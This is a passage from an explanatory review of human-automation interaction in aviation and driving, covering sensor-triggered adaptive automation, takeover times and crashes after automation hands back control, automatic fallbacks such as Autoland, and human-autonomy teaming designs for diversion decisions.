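| Another participant's key presses | 82% | 71% | 128 | 60.5 |

Overall, none of the differences between the two brain-wave groups was statistically significant. When the researchers divided people by their scores on a complacency questionnaire, however, high scorers recalled fewer displays than low scorers if the switches followed someone else's brain waves, but not if the switches followed their own. These subgroups were small, and the questionnaire may partly measure general inattention, as Gawron's experiment suggested.

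People who chose when to switch the automation managed fuel significantly worse than those who received the same switches without choosing them, and they rated their workload higher. Deciding when to ask for help was apparently an additional task. The group whose own brain waves controlled the switching rated its workload 20.3% lower than the choosers did, though performance did not differ significantly between these two groups. They came from separate experiments, so other differences could have contributed.

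Earlier studies of the index had more encouraging results. Bailey and colleagues point out that some of them compared negative feedback with positive feedback, which drives people towards the extremes. Because positive feedback is designed to destabilise the operator, outperforming it is weak evidence that negative feedback helps. Another study found that people steered about 15% better with the adaptive system than entirely by hand, but that comparison cannot separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of having any help.

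*The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) examined how much automation to use and how long to leave it on. Participants did a main control task and monitored gauges as a secondary task. The automation ran at a low, intermediate or high level for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, with fully manual and fully automated control for comparison. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis describing what appears to be the same experiment, reports thirty participants.

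The level of automation mostly determined how well people did the main task and how well they understood it. Low automation gave the best performance, while intermediate levels gave better situation awareness without improving performance or reducing workload. The share of time under automation mostly affected the workload of the main task and the gauge watching, which improved when the automation ran for longer. A designer therefore can't assume that the best level and the best duration, chosen separately, will make the best combination. Kaber and Endsley scheduled the changes in automation in advance, so their results cannot show whether measuring the operator is worthwhile.

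Adaptive automation has worked better when the operator's performance triggered it. In a military experiment, people supervised several uncrewed vehicles, and the automation began helping when they missed too many changes on their display. They then noticed more changes, with less workload, than people whose automation did not adapt. Missed changes are direct evidence of the problem that the help addresses, unlike a brain-wave index, which is an indirect sign. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) describes a comparison in which heart-rate triggers moved tasks between person and machine more often than performance triggers did. The benefits varied by task, and more switching was not necessarily better.

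### What the sensors can pick up

No sensor measures engagement itself. Each picks up something that often goes with it, and the weaknesses differ enough to affect the choice.

| Sensor | What it can pick up | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Brain waves | Changes in alertness and effort, even when the operator does nothing | Movement contaminates the signal, and different mental states can look alike |
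| Heart rate | Effort and arousal | Stress, fatigue and surprise can all change it |
| Eyelid closure | Drowsiness | An alert operator who is attending to the wrong thing |
| Gaze | Which displays the operator has neglected | Whether the operator understood what they looked at |
| Control inputs | Late, erratic or illogical actions | Slow changes while the automation is flying, when there are few inputs |
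| Response prompts | Whether the operator can respond now | Clicking from habit, and the cost of the interruption |

The engagement index shows how hard these signals are to interpret. In *Measuring aviator workload using EEG*, researchers expected the same ratio to rise when they gave army aviators a heavier workload. If it does, a high value could mean that a pilot is usefully absorbed or close to overload, and only in the second case should the pilot's workload be reduced.

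Laboratory results can still be good. Hamann and Carstengerdes (2022), in *Investigating mental workload-induced changes in cortical oxygenation and frontal theta activity*, combined EEG with a light-based measurement of oxygen in the brain's blood supply. With 35 participants in a simulated flight, they could distinguish all the workload levels they had created. But in a study described in the review *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, brain, heart and skin measurements explained only 2.2% of the variation in the workload reported by 14 experienced F-16 pilots flying a realistic simulated mission. The researchers attributed this partly to differences between individuals, the pilots' own ways of managing their workload, and modest differences between the conditions. Hamann and Carstengerdes had increased the difficulty in deliberate steps, which rarely happens in real flights.

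*Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* lists several EEG detectors tested in simulators. One distinguished normal, low-workload and high-workload states with about 86% accuracy in ten pilots. Another distinguished fatigue, workload, distraction and normal states with 75% accuracy in seven. *One size does not fit all* reports workload estimates from as little as 12 seconds of data and suggests that such estimates could switch automation on. At 86% accuracy, a system that made an estimate every 12 seconds would get about 42 of its 300 estimates wrong each hour. Errors would probably come in runs, so waiting for several similar estimates before acting would remove only some of them. Overload is also rare in cruise, so most overload detections there could be false, as most alarms for rare faults are.

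Field evidence is even scarcer. According to the review *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, no study had built a model to predict controllers' vigilance and validated it on live operational data. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a paper on handovers in partly automated cars, warns that workload estimates from bodily signals are hard to replicate and depend heavily on interpretation.

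### Looking without understanding

Eye tracking seems more concrete because a computer can record whether a pilot looked at the airspeed. But Mumaw and Billman argue in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that this falls far short of showing whether the pilot understood it.

In one experiment, 20 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. During cruise, the researchers put the autopilot into a mode in which the aircraft would not start its planned descent, and the display showed the name of that mode. Four pilots made sure they had the correct mode before the descent was due. Of the other sixteen, nine looked at the wrong mode on the display and did nothing about it, though an eye tracker would have recorded them as having checked the display. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain the failure.

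A pilot can also look at an instrument while thinking about something else, such as a complicated radio message. Conversely, pilots can notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking straight at it. Pupil size might help to detect wandering thoughts. In the drone experiment by Gouraud and colleagues, people's pupils were smaller when their minds wandered than when they were focused. But their pupils were also smaller when they were thinking about something related to the task, such as their own performance, so a detector based on this result might interrupt a pilot who was usefully thinking ahead.

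A pilot who has not looked at the airspeed for a long time probably doesn't know what it is, but a recent look doesn't show that they do. A designer could therefore use gaze to find neglected instruments, allowing less time between looks when readings change quickly. Mumaw and Billman recommend looking at what pilots do to find out whether they understand. A pilot who corrects a wrong mode has probably seen it, understood it and worked out the consequences. Asking pilots what they expect the aircraft to do next can show which of these steps failed.

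### When the automation surprises its operator

Even with perfect sensors, adaptive automation could cause trouble by changing what it does. Operators already lose track of ordinary modes, as in many of the cases on Gawron's list, and adaptive automation adds changes that nobody commanded, triggered by a signal the operator can't observe. A pilot can predict that the autopilot will level off at the selected altitude, but not when their own alpha waves will cross a threshold.

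An emergency is the worst time for such a change. If a pilot's effort rises sharply while they are diagnosing a fault by moving the controls, a loop that takes over the steering removes both the work and the information the pilot was getting from it. The pilot's effort may then fall because the work is gone, and the loop could wrongly classify the drop as recovery or boredom and give the steering back.

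One reply is to let the operator choose when to get help. That removes most of the surprise, but Bailey's second experiment suggests that it adds work. However, the experiment tested an awkward form of choice in which help came in 10-second bursts, and most people used it only about 7% of the time. Choosing might be much less of a burden if operators could delegate a whole task for as long as it takes, as discussed later under teamwork.

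Another approach is to announce each change. Scallen and colleagues altered the steering display at every switch so that the pilots knew which mode they were in. This works well when the machine gives work to a bored operator, who has attention to spare. An overloaded operator may miss the announcement, as people guiding simulated aircraft missed alarms, or may have to interrupt an important task to read it. Asking an overloaded operator for permission before each change is no better.

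The most promising response is to adjust only the information the operator receives and leave control alone. Vogl gives a hypothetical example of a pilot flying an approach by hand. The pilot's gaze narrows, radio replies slow down and the aircraft begins to stray from its path. The computer can't determine whether the cause is fatigue or overload, but it predicts that the aircraft is likely to leave its permitted path within 30 seconds. It postpones a minor reminder on the pilot's tablet and shows it again once the approach has settled. It doesn't touch the flight controls or any critical alert. If the prediction is wrong, the main effect is that the reminder arrives late.

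*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* applies this caution by scaling the system's response to the strength of the evidence about the pilot. Weak evidence justifies only further monitoring or a request for confirmation. Moderate evidence justifies simplifying or postponing information that isn't critical. Only strong evidence and severe consequences justify recommending that the pilot hand over a task or taking a safety action authorised in advance. Vogl adds that designers need rules for when an adjustment starts, how long it lasts, when it ends and how the operator can override it. If the sensors fail, the system must not treat the missing estimate as a sign that the operator is fine.

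Nobody has yet shown that these rules improve safety, and Vogl presents his scheme as a proposal to test. Adjusting information also has limited benefit, since postponing a reminder won't restore a pilot's flying skill or wake someone who is falling asleep. Still, detectors that are wrong this often should control only functions whose errors do little harm.

### Whether pilots will accept it

Pilots also have to accept the monitoring. In Bailey's experiments, researchers rubbed participants' scalps with alcohol and gel before attaching the electrodes, and it would be hard to ask this of a crew before every flight. Headbands and cameras are less trouble, but *Real-Time Cognitive State Monitoring via Physiological Signals in Commercial Aviation* (2026) found that operational use remained limited. It called for less intrusive systems designed around pilots and for long-term trials in real working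 conditions.

There is little evidence about what pilots would tolerate. Experiments with volunteers don't settle the question, because volunteers have agreed to the sensors and their jobs don't depend on the readings. What happens to the data may matter as much as comfort. A false detection of drowsiness is harmless in the cockpit if it only postpones a reminder, but in an employer's files it could lead to questions about a pilot's fitness to fly. Pilots who feared this would have good reason to cover the camera. Deleting the data after each flight would reduce that fear, but investigators would lose evidence they sometimes badly need, such as the signs of fatigue that the BEA lacked for flight 447.

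An off switch would also make it easier for pilots to accept being monitored, as long as the aircraft was safe with the sensors off. That condition is harder to meet with one pilot in the cockpit. Hamann et al. (2026) warn that watching the automation for long, uneventful periods could leave a lone pilot mentally tired and out of the loop, and the sensors might also have to detect an incapacitated pilot. An airline that relied on them for that could hardly let the pilot turn them off.

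## Handing control back to the person

Adaptive automation can wait for a convenient moment to return work to the operator, but most handovers of control to the operator can't be delayed, because they happen when the automation has reached the limit of what it can do. The time the operator needs to take over and the time available before harm occurs are then both measured in seconds.

### Six steps and a time budget

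A handover has six steps, which can overlap. A driver may reach for the wheel before knowing what is wrong.

| Step | Driver, when a stopped car blocks the lane | Pilot, when ice has made the autopilot disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the alert while watching a film | Hears the disconnection alarm |
| Look | Raises their eyes to the road | Checks speed, height and the angle of the wings |
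| Understand | Realises that the car ahead is not moving | Realises that the aircraft is close to a stall |
| Decide | Chooses between braking and changing lanes | Chooses to lower the nose |
| Act | Presses the brake | Moves the controls |
| Stabilise | Returns to a steady speed and lane position | Returns to steady flight |

Researchers who study automated cars usually measure *takeover time*, which runs from the alert, or the event itself, to the driver's first steering or braking input. This measure leaves out the time the driver then needs to steady the car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) found in two simulator experiments that drivers needed eight to ten seconds to steady their steering and speed.

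The *time budget* is the time between the alert and the point where the automation can no longer cope. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 papers, defines it as the takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies that recommended a budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds. The total of 8.65 seconds is longer than the seven-second warning many experiments use.

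A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 210 metres in seven seconds. If a stopped car is 210 metres ahead, the driver must brake early enough to stop within whatever distance is left:

| Takeover time | Distance left when braking starts | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds | 128 metres | 3.5 m/s² |
| 4 seconds | 90 metres | 5.0 m/s² |
| 5 seconds | 60 metres | 7.5 m/s² |
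| 6 seconds | 30 metres | 15 m/s², beyond an ordinary car |

A driver who has to stop after a seven-second warning has at most about five seconds to start braking. Hard braking on a dry road is about 8 m/s², and at that rate the car needs 56 metres to stop, so the driver has to start within 5.1 seconds of the alert. If a slippery road limits braking to 4 m/s², the driver has only 3.25 seconds.

### How long drivers take

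The 2.72-second average in the first row comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest collection of takeover measurements. It pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and so had no reason to hurry.

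Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model of how circumstances change the average. Its baseline is an urgent event with an audible alert, in a car that lets drivers do other things until they need to take over. In this baseline, the driver is looking at a task on a device they are not holding, and no other traffic affects their decision.

| Circumstances | Estimated mean takeover time |
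|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.15 seconds |
| The alert also vibrates | 1.80 seconds |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| The driver must allow for other traffic | 2.58 seconds |
| The alert makes no sound | 2.66 seconds |
| The driver is holding the device | 2.71 seconds |
| The event is not urgent | 3.43 seconds |

In experiments that directly measured the effect of practice, people took back control a second faster the second time than the first. A trial that puts each driver through several handovers will therefore overstate how well the design would work in a driver's first real emergency.

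Drivers can take over quickly and still drive badly. A second meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, covered 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and swerving and moderately more crashes. Urgent events probably explain some of this, because they make drivers react quickly and also make crashes harder to avoid. Drivers with more time may use it to check their mirrors, so a slow takeover doesn't necessarily mean poor performance.

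None of these averages is safe to use as a design value. As Zhang and colleagues point out, crashes depend on the slowest responses, and the averages leave out drivers who never reacted. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. The two meta-analyses' results on traffic also differ. In the first, having to allow for other road users slowed drivers, while in the second, heavier traffic went with faster takeovers.

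Liang and colleagues found recommended time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. They favour an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long each driver will need and adds a buffer. That would rely on the same uncertain estimates of the driver's state as other adaptive automation, and an estimate that is too short would leave the driver with too little time. Giving everyone a very long warning is also risky, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve and then worsen as the budget grows, but nobody has yet measured which budget works best.

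### When the automation hides the problem

A time budget works only if the warning comes before the automation reaches its limit. But Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a growing problem by correcting for it. The operator may then see no clear sign of trouble until the automation disconnects.

Suppose an autopilot can apply up to 20 units of control to keep the wings level, and ice on one wing requires another unit every 10 seconds. For 200 seconds the aircraft flies almost normally. Then the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, which removes all 20 units of correction at once. The pilot has to replace them immediately, and has lost the 200 seconds in which leaving the icy cloud would have been easy.

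Comair flight 3272 shows how little time pilots can have when automation hands back control. The twin-propeller Embraer EMB-120 was flying from Covington, Kentucky, to Detroit in January 1997 with 29 people aboard. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Comair Findings*, it carried no significant ice when it began its descent. As it descended on autopilot, it lost speed and rolled to the left. The National Transportation Safety Board found that uneven power from the two engines made the roll worse.

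At 15:54:24 the roll passed the autopilot's 45-degree limit, and the disconnection warning sounded. One second later the control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* describes how the roll then quickly reached 140 degrees, most of the way to upside down, and the nose dropped to 50 degrees below the horizon in the accident, which killed everyone on board.

This handover was bad because the pilots took over an aircraft that was already rolled past 45 degrees and close to a stall, and they had to work out why while recovering it. Drivers' reaction times are only a rough stand-in for pilots', but a pilot as quick as the average driver in the urgent starting case would first move the controls after 2.15 seconds, more than a second after the stall warning began. A stall warning normally leaves some room for recovery, so the pilots still had a chance after it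 began. Understanding the problem takes longer than reacting. On flight 447, 11 seconds passed between the disconnection and a pilot's announcement that they had lost the speeds.

A pilot flying by hand would have had a better chance of feeling the aircraft become harder to hold level. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) reports that after the Detroit crash the NTSB recommended requiring airline pilots of propeller-driven turbine aircraft to switch off the autopilot whenever they turned on the ice protection. Flying by hand in bad weather takes attention that the crew also needs for planning a way out of it. AIN also describes a measure for another aircraft, the MU-2, that disconnects the autopilot before a stall so that the pilot can prevent it, and asks why the same measure was not important for the type that crashed.

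Cars can return control to the driver just as abruptly. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of a 2022 crash in China. The car, a Level 2 model that steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, entered a curved exit ramp at 111 km/h without slowing down.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
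|---|---|
| 2.4 | The steering assistance switches off without a warning |
| 1.75 | The remaining assistance switches off, and the car leaves its lane |
| 0.75 | The driver brakes and steers |
| 0 | The car hits the guardrail at 87 km/h |

The driver acted 1.65 seconds after the steering assistance ended, well under the 2.72-second average. They would have had to start braking within about 0.4 seconds, at 8 m/s², to stop before the guardrail.

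Li and colleagues then tested two Level 2 cars on a closed track. When the cars could not hold their lane in a bend, they warned the driver less than 0.8 seconds before crossing the line, and the lane-keeping switched off at the same moment. From these tests, the researchers calculated that a driver needs at least 4.12 seconds' warning of an obstacle ahead, adding the 2.72-second average to the 1.40 seconds that experienced test drivers had left before a collision when they took over. The figure is therefore too short for slower or less skilled drivers and is not a safe minimum.

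### Eyes on the obstacle, hands on the wheel

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers on a Swedish test track supervised a car that seemed to drive itself almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved aside to reveal an inflatable car or a garbage bag in the lane. The automation neither braked nor warned them. Of the 76 drivers who faced this, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, and more time would not have been enough for them.

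The drivers had been told that the car might not react to objects in its lane and that they were responsible for intervening. They were also reminded whenever they looked away too often or for too long. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the video second by second in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, as the car came over a crest. The car in front hid it again at about 8 seconds and uncovered it at about 3 seconds. Eleven seconds is a long time to respond by the standards of the takeover experiments.

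Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to how many crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. The crash rate was about the same for the inflatable car (8 of 30) as for the garbage bag (13 of 46), so the drivers did not simply decide that a bag was safe to hit.

The difference between the drivers was their trust in the automation, which they rated after the event. The table leaves out four drivers whose trust was in the middle of the scale. Its times are medians, counted back from the obstacle.

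| | Low trust (26 drivers) | High trust (46 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First visible surprise | 7.3 seconds before | 7.6 seconds before |
| Start of steering | 1.9 seconds before | 1.1 seconds before |
| Crashes | 0 | 21 |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, so the high-trust drivers as a group were no slower to notice, but they were slower to act. About half of those who crashed never steered. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to deal with the obstacle.

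The ratings of trust are weaker evidence than the video. Drivers who have just hit something may say they did so because they trusted the car, whatever they felt beforehand. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and an inflatable car on a test track is less frightening than a real one. Still, it is hard to explain why people would watch an obstacle for seconds without steering unless they thought the car would steer for them.

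Visible attention is therefore as poor a measure of readiness in these drivers as it was in the pilots who looked at the wrong autopilot mode and did nothing. Detecting hands on the wheel is no better, because it cannot show whether the driver has understood that the car will not brake, or has decided to brake. Hands on the wheel may still help with other failures, such as the car suddenly steering the wrong way, which a driver might resist by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that an alert would have prompted earlier action, though they did not test one.

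### Warning earlier, letting go in steps and sharing control

An early warning alerts the operator before the automation reaches its limit. The system should base the alert on the predicted time left rather than a fixed share of the limit, because the best share depends on how fast the problem is growing. If the autopilot can apply L units, is already using x and needs r more each second, it has (L − x)/r seconds left. Suppose L is 20 and the crew needs 60 seconds. If ice increases the amount needed by 0.1 units a second, the alert can wait until the autopilot is using 14 units. At 0.3 units a second, the alert has to come at 2 units.

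A warning before the autopilot disconnects can still leave the crew little time to diagnose the problem. accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries* describes an airliner that slowed from 144 to 130 knots while climbing in icing conditions, in the 26 seconds before its nose and left wing dropped and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had not noticed the loss of speed. An alert halfway through those 26 seconds would have given them about 13 seconds, which is short but much better than none. An earlier alert would also sound on many flights where the speed dips and recovers. A continuous display of how hard the autopilot is working avoids those false alarms, but it helps only a crew that looks at it.

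In a stepwise release, the automation returns one function at a time, for example handing back steering while still controlling speed. This gives the operator less to take over at once, if each step lasts longer than a slow operator needs and the operator knows which functions are now theirs. The car in the 2022 crash also released control in two steps, but they were silent and only 0.65 seconds apart. A simpler improvement would be to leave lane-keeping on while its warning sounds, until the driver is clearly steering.

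With shared control, the person and the machine both act all the time. The operator feels the forces and keeps some skill, so there is less to hand over. But the operator has to actually contribute to the control. In the Swedish experiment, drivers with their hands on the wheel were resting them on a wheel that turned by itself. Victor and colleagues concluded that automation should either manage without the driver or make it unmistakable that it needs an active driver. A designer can also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the machine intervenes only when the driver is distracted. The drawback is that the operator gets less relief from the work, and that relief is why many people wanted the automation.

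### Fallbacks that need no person

If people cannot take over in time, the machine can bring itself to a safe state. Garmin's Autoland does this in light aircraft by flying to an airport and landing without help from anyone on board.

King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes Autoland's first real use, in a 1984 Beechcraft King Air whose owner had added the system in 2025. McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* reports that the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure on 20 December 2025 after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Loss of pressure at high altitude can make pilots pass out, so waiting for a person to respond could be fatal. The system activated by itself and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and nobody was hurt.

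The two pilots were conscious throughout. According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, they were confused at first, then chose to leave the system on and monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. The system worked in a real emergency, but the pilots could have switched it off if it had gone wrong. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of passing a single test.

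Driverless taxis have a much longer record. Waymo runs them without anyone at the wheel, so the car itself must deal with whatever it meets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after its cars missed ramp closures and construction zones in April and May. One passenger said his taxi sped up as it drove through a construction zone, with police chasing it.

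The corrections did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too and continued testing there with trained people behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, so people are again doing the supervision that the driverless design was meant to eliminate.

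The Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and Waymo's own figures show 82% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. A fallback can evidently be safer than a person on average and still fail badly in a particular situation. Autoland had an easier problem, because an instrument can measure cabin pressure and a runway is a known safe place to end up. A taxi has to recognise from cones, signs and police cars that its planned route has closed before any fallback can begin. Stopping can also cause trouble, as when Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco.

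Automatic fallback is the best choice when the machine can reliably detect that something is wrong and can reach a safe end state. If either condition is not met, the designer still needs a person and must give that person enough time to take over.

### Recognising a handover that cannot work

A reviewer can test a proposed handover by comparing the time available with the time needed. The time available runs from the first sign an operator could realistically notice to the last moment when their action would still prevent harm. The time needed is the total for the first five steps, plus whatever part of the sixth must be complete by that last moment. If the time needed is longer, the handover cannot work, however good the operator is.

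Designers can make the margin between the time available and the time needed look larger than it is. They may count the available time up to the collision instead of the last useful moment to brake, which turned five seconds into seven in the example above. They may use an average for the time needed, although roughly half of operators could be slower. They may have timed people who knew that a handover was coming, or stopped the clock when a hand touched the controls. A reviewer should ask for the slowest responses in the trial, any failures to respond, and the results from each person's first handover.

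Some designs can be seen to fail without measuring how operators respond. If the automation disconnects only at its limit and gives no earlier sign, the operator may have almost no time to respond, as happened to Comair's pilots. If the operator cannot tell from the displays what the automation was correcting for, there is no upper limit on the time needed to understand the situation. If operators believe that the machine will act, as the drivers on the test track did, they may wait until even a long warning has run out.

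Louder alarms and more practice can help when the driver needs only a little more time. In the driving experiments, adding sound or vibration to a purely visual alert saved about 1.4 seconds, and a previous takeover saved about one second. A design that gives the driver five seconds too little needs a larger change, such as sensors that detect the problem from further away or a lower speed. At 20 metres per second instead of 30, the same 210 metres gives the driver 10.5 seconds, and the car needs less than half the distance to stop.

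## Designing automation to work as a team member

When pilots take over from an autopilot, they usually have to work out from the instruments what was happening and what the autopilot was about to do, which they could have asked a human colleague. Some researchers therefore want automation to help its operator as a good colleague would, both before and during a handover. They call this *human-autonomy teaming*, in which automation is designed to share goals, plans and limits with its operator.

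### What a good second pilot adds

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) summarises the US regulator's guidance for the monitoring pilot, who should watch the aircraft and its systems, call out deviations, and do the jobs that don't involve steering. Machines already do much of this work.

A good monitoring pilot does things that an altitude alert can't. They say what they are about to do, so that the other pilot can object. They notice when the other pilot is busy and take over the radio. They save minor remarks for later, but interrupt at once if the aircraft is losing speed. They also admit what they don't know. "We've lost the speeds and I don't know why" is more useful than a confident wrong diagnosis, because the other pilot then knows what still needs checking.

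Human colleagues often fall short as team members. The monitoring pilot on Air France flight 447 read out fault messages in no clear order while the aircraft climbed. Designers are therefore trying to copy a good crew member at their best rather than an average one.

### Four requirements and a warning

The psychologist Gary Klein and four colleagues turned these habits into requirements in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004). The parties must commit to working together, which includes giving notice when they can no longer do their part. Each must be able to predict roughly what the other will do and redirect the other when priorities change. They must also maintain common ground, the shared knowledge they rely on, and repair it when they begin to understand the situation differently.

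An autopilot that silently corrects for ice on one wing meets some of these requirements. The pilot can redirect it by selecting a new heading and, for a while, can predict what it will do. But the pilot and autopilot lack common ground, because the pilot thinks the aircraft is flying normally. The autopilot also gives no warning that it is about to disengage.

Klein and colleagues' ten challenges include managing attention and limiting the effort that coordination takes, so they didn't assume that more communication is always better.

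Mica Endsley, who developed the most widely used account of situation awareness, gives more cautious guidance. She advises designers to help operators understand a situation before automating their decisions. She also recommends using few modes, making the current one obvious, and clearly displaying what the automation is doing and will do next. Xu (2021) reports in *User Centered Design (VII)* that Endsley expects Bainbridge's irony to persist in more autonomous systems, because operators pay less attention to a system as it becomes more capable and reliable.

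The two sets of advice can conflict. A system that recommends an airport and explains why helps maintain common ground with the pilot, but it still starts with a decision that Endsley would rather leave to the pilot.

### Plays and weights

NASA built several of these ideas into an experimental ground station, which Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. One operator monitored up to 30 airliners and helped their pilots when something went wrong. The design followed three principles: two-way communication about goals and reasons, transparency about why the automation recommended something, and an interface that left the operator in charge of dividing the work.

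The operator divided the work with the automation by calling *plays*, which *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station* describes as predefined, dynamic task sequences. The name comes from team sports, where one call sets several players moving. The station had 13 plays. Selecting the medical emergency play, for example, brought up a checklist with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. It also started a program that ranked airports for a diversion, with settings suited to a sick passenger.

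A play changes the division of work only when the operator calls it, so it avoids the surprise of automation that switches according to the operator's brain waves. It should also burden the operator less than the repeated requests for help in Bailey's experiment, because one selection delegates a whole set of tasks. NASA did not compare the two, however.

The diversion program scored each airport on factors such as flying time, weather and medical care, then combined the scores using a weight for each factor. In one example, it ranked Cheyenne first because the airport was three nautical miles from a trauma centre. Denver's airport was closer to the aircraft but farther from a trauma centre. An operator who cared more about landing soon could change the weights and rerun the ranking.

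Suppose Cheyenne scores 9 out of 10 for medical care and 6 for flying time, while Denver scores 6 and 8. With these invented scores, the weights decide the recommendation:

| Weight on medical care | Weight on flying time | Cheyenne | Denver | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 6.8 | Cheyenne |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 7.4 | Denver |

This is a modest but useful form of two-way communication. The operator can see why Cheyenne came first and correct the priorities without rejecting the whole analysis. But changing the weights only helps with factors the program includes. If Denver has just closed its runways and the program has no data on closures, changing the weights will not reveal the closure.

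### One diversion, handled two ways

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave professional pilots a realistic case in which a flight from Geneva to London loses an engine during the climb. Geneva is close but has mountains around it and a fairly strong crosswind. Paris Charles de Gaulle is farther away but has excellent facilities.

Many airlines teach pilots to make such decisions with a sequence called FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The dash marks a pause to reflect before deciding.

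The table compares how the diversion unfolds with conventional automation and with a teaming design that combines NASA's plays with a display from Zhang and colleagues' study. Nobody has tested this exact combination. Every entry needs the pilots' attention. "Interrupts" means the machine chooses when they give it, and "waits" means the pilots choose.

| Stage | Conventional automation | Teaming design |
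|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | Waits: the pilots look up weather and runways in separate places | Waits: one display lists nearby airports and highlights possible problems |
| The engine fails | Interrupts: an alarm sounds and a checklist appears | Interrupts: the same alarm and checklist, with no diversion advice yet |
| Facts | Waits: the pilots collect weather, runway and fuel figures and put them together | Waits: a pilot calls the engine-failure play, and the system collects the figures |
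| Options and risks | Waits: the pilots compare airports in their heads or on paper | Waits: the pilots read the factors and weights, change any that don't fit, and consider what is missing |
| Decision | Waits: the pilots agree on an airport | Waits: the pilots enter their choice, and only then see the system's ranking |
| Execution | Waits: the pilots enter the new route | Waits: the system prepares the route, and the pilots check and approve it |
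| Check | Waits: the pilots look up the weather again | Interrupts: an alert appears if a change rules out the chosen airport |

The teaming design removes most of the searching and copying. It adds some reading and one possible interruption, which is worthwhile if it comes only when the plan no longer works. The design's weak point is the instruction to consider what is missing, because the screen cannot show pilots a factor the designer left out, and a tidy table may make them less likely to look for one.

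Timing is also harder to get right than it looks in the table. In the study, securing the failed engine took several minutes, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that the pilots had to reorient themselves before choosing an airport. A good design would keep the list of airports up to date during those minutes without drawing attention to it. NASA's ground station, by contrast, played spoken announcements while the operator and the pilots were talking.

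### What the operators did

Four airline dispatchers and two pilots tried the NASA station. Each worked through two 50-minute scenarios of about six diversions, one with the teaming features and one without. Both versions had the diversion program and some explanation of its choices. Only the teaming version showed the weights and let people change them. Its checklists were electronic and marked which tasks the automation would do.

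All six preferred the teaming version, including for reducing workload. They were also more confident that they had chosen suitable airports, at 7.83 out of 9 compared with 6.33 without the features (p = 0.01). Most of the other differences between the two scenarios were too small or too variable to be significant. These ratings are encouraging for a prototype, but a persuasive display could just as easily raise an operator's confidence in a bad diversion.

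Zhang and colleagues studied the decisions of 32 professional pilots, who each worked alone in a simulator. They divided the pilots into four groups of eight. The first group had a plain table of airports. The second also had recommendations after the emergency began. The third had continuous hints, which highlighted possible problems at nearby airports from normal flight onwards but recommended nothing. The fourth had hints in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

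In the final scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it had no traffic data. Other diverted flights were filling Hanover. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic. The table also gives the average time each group saved in the engine-failure scenario, compared with the plain table.

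| What the pilots had | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved after the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
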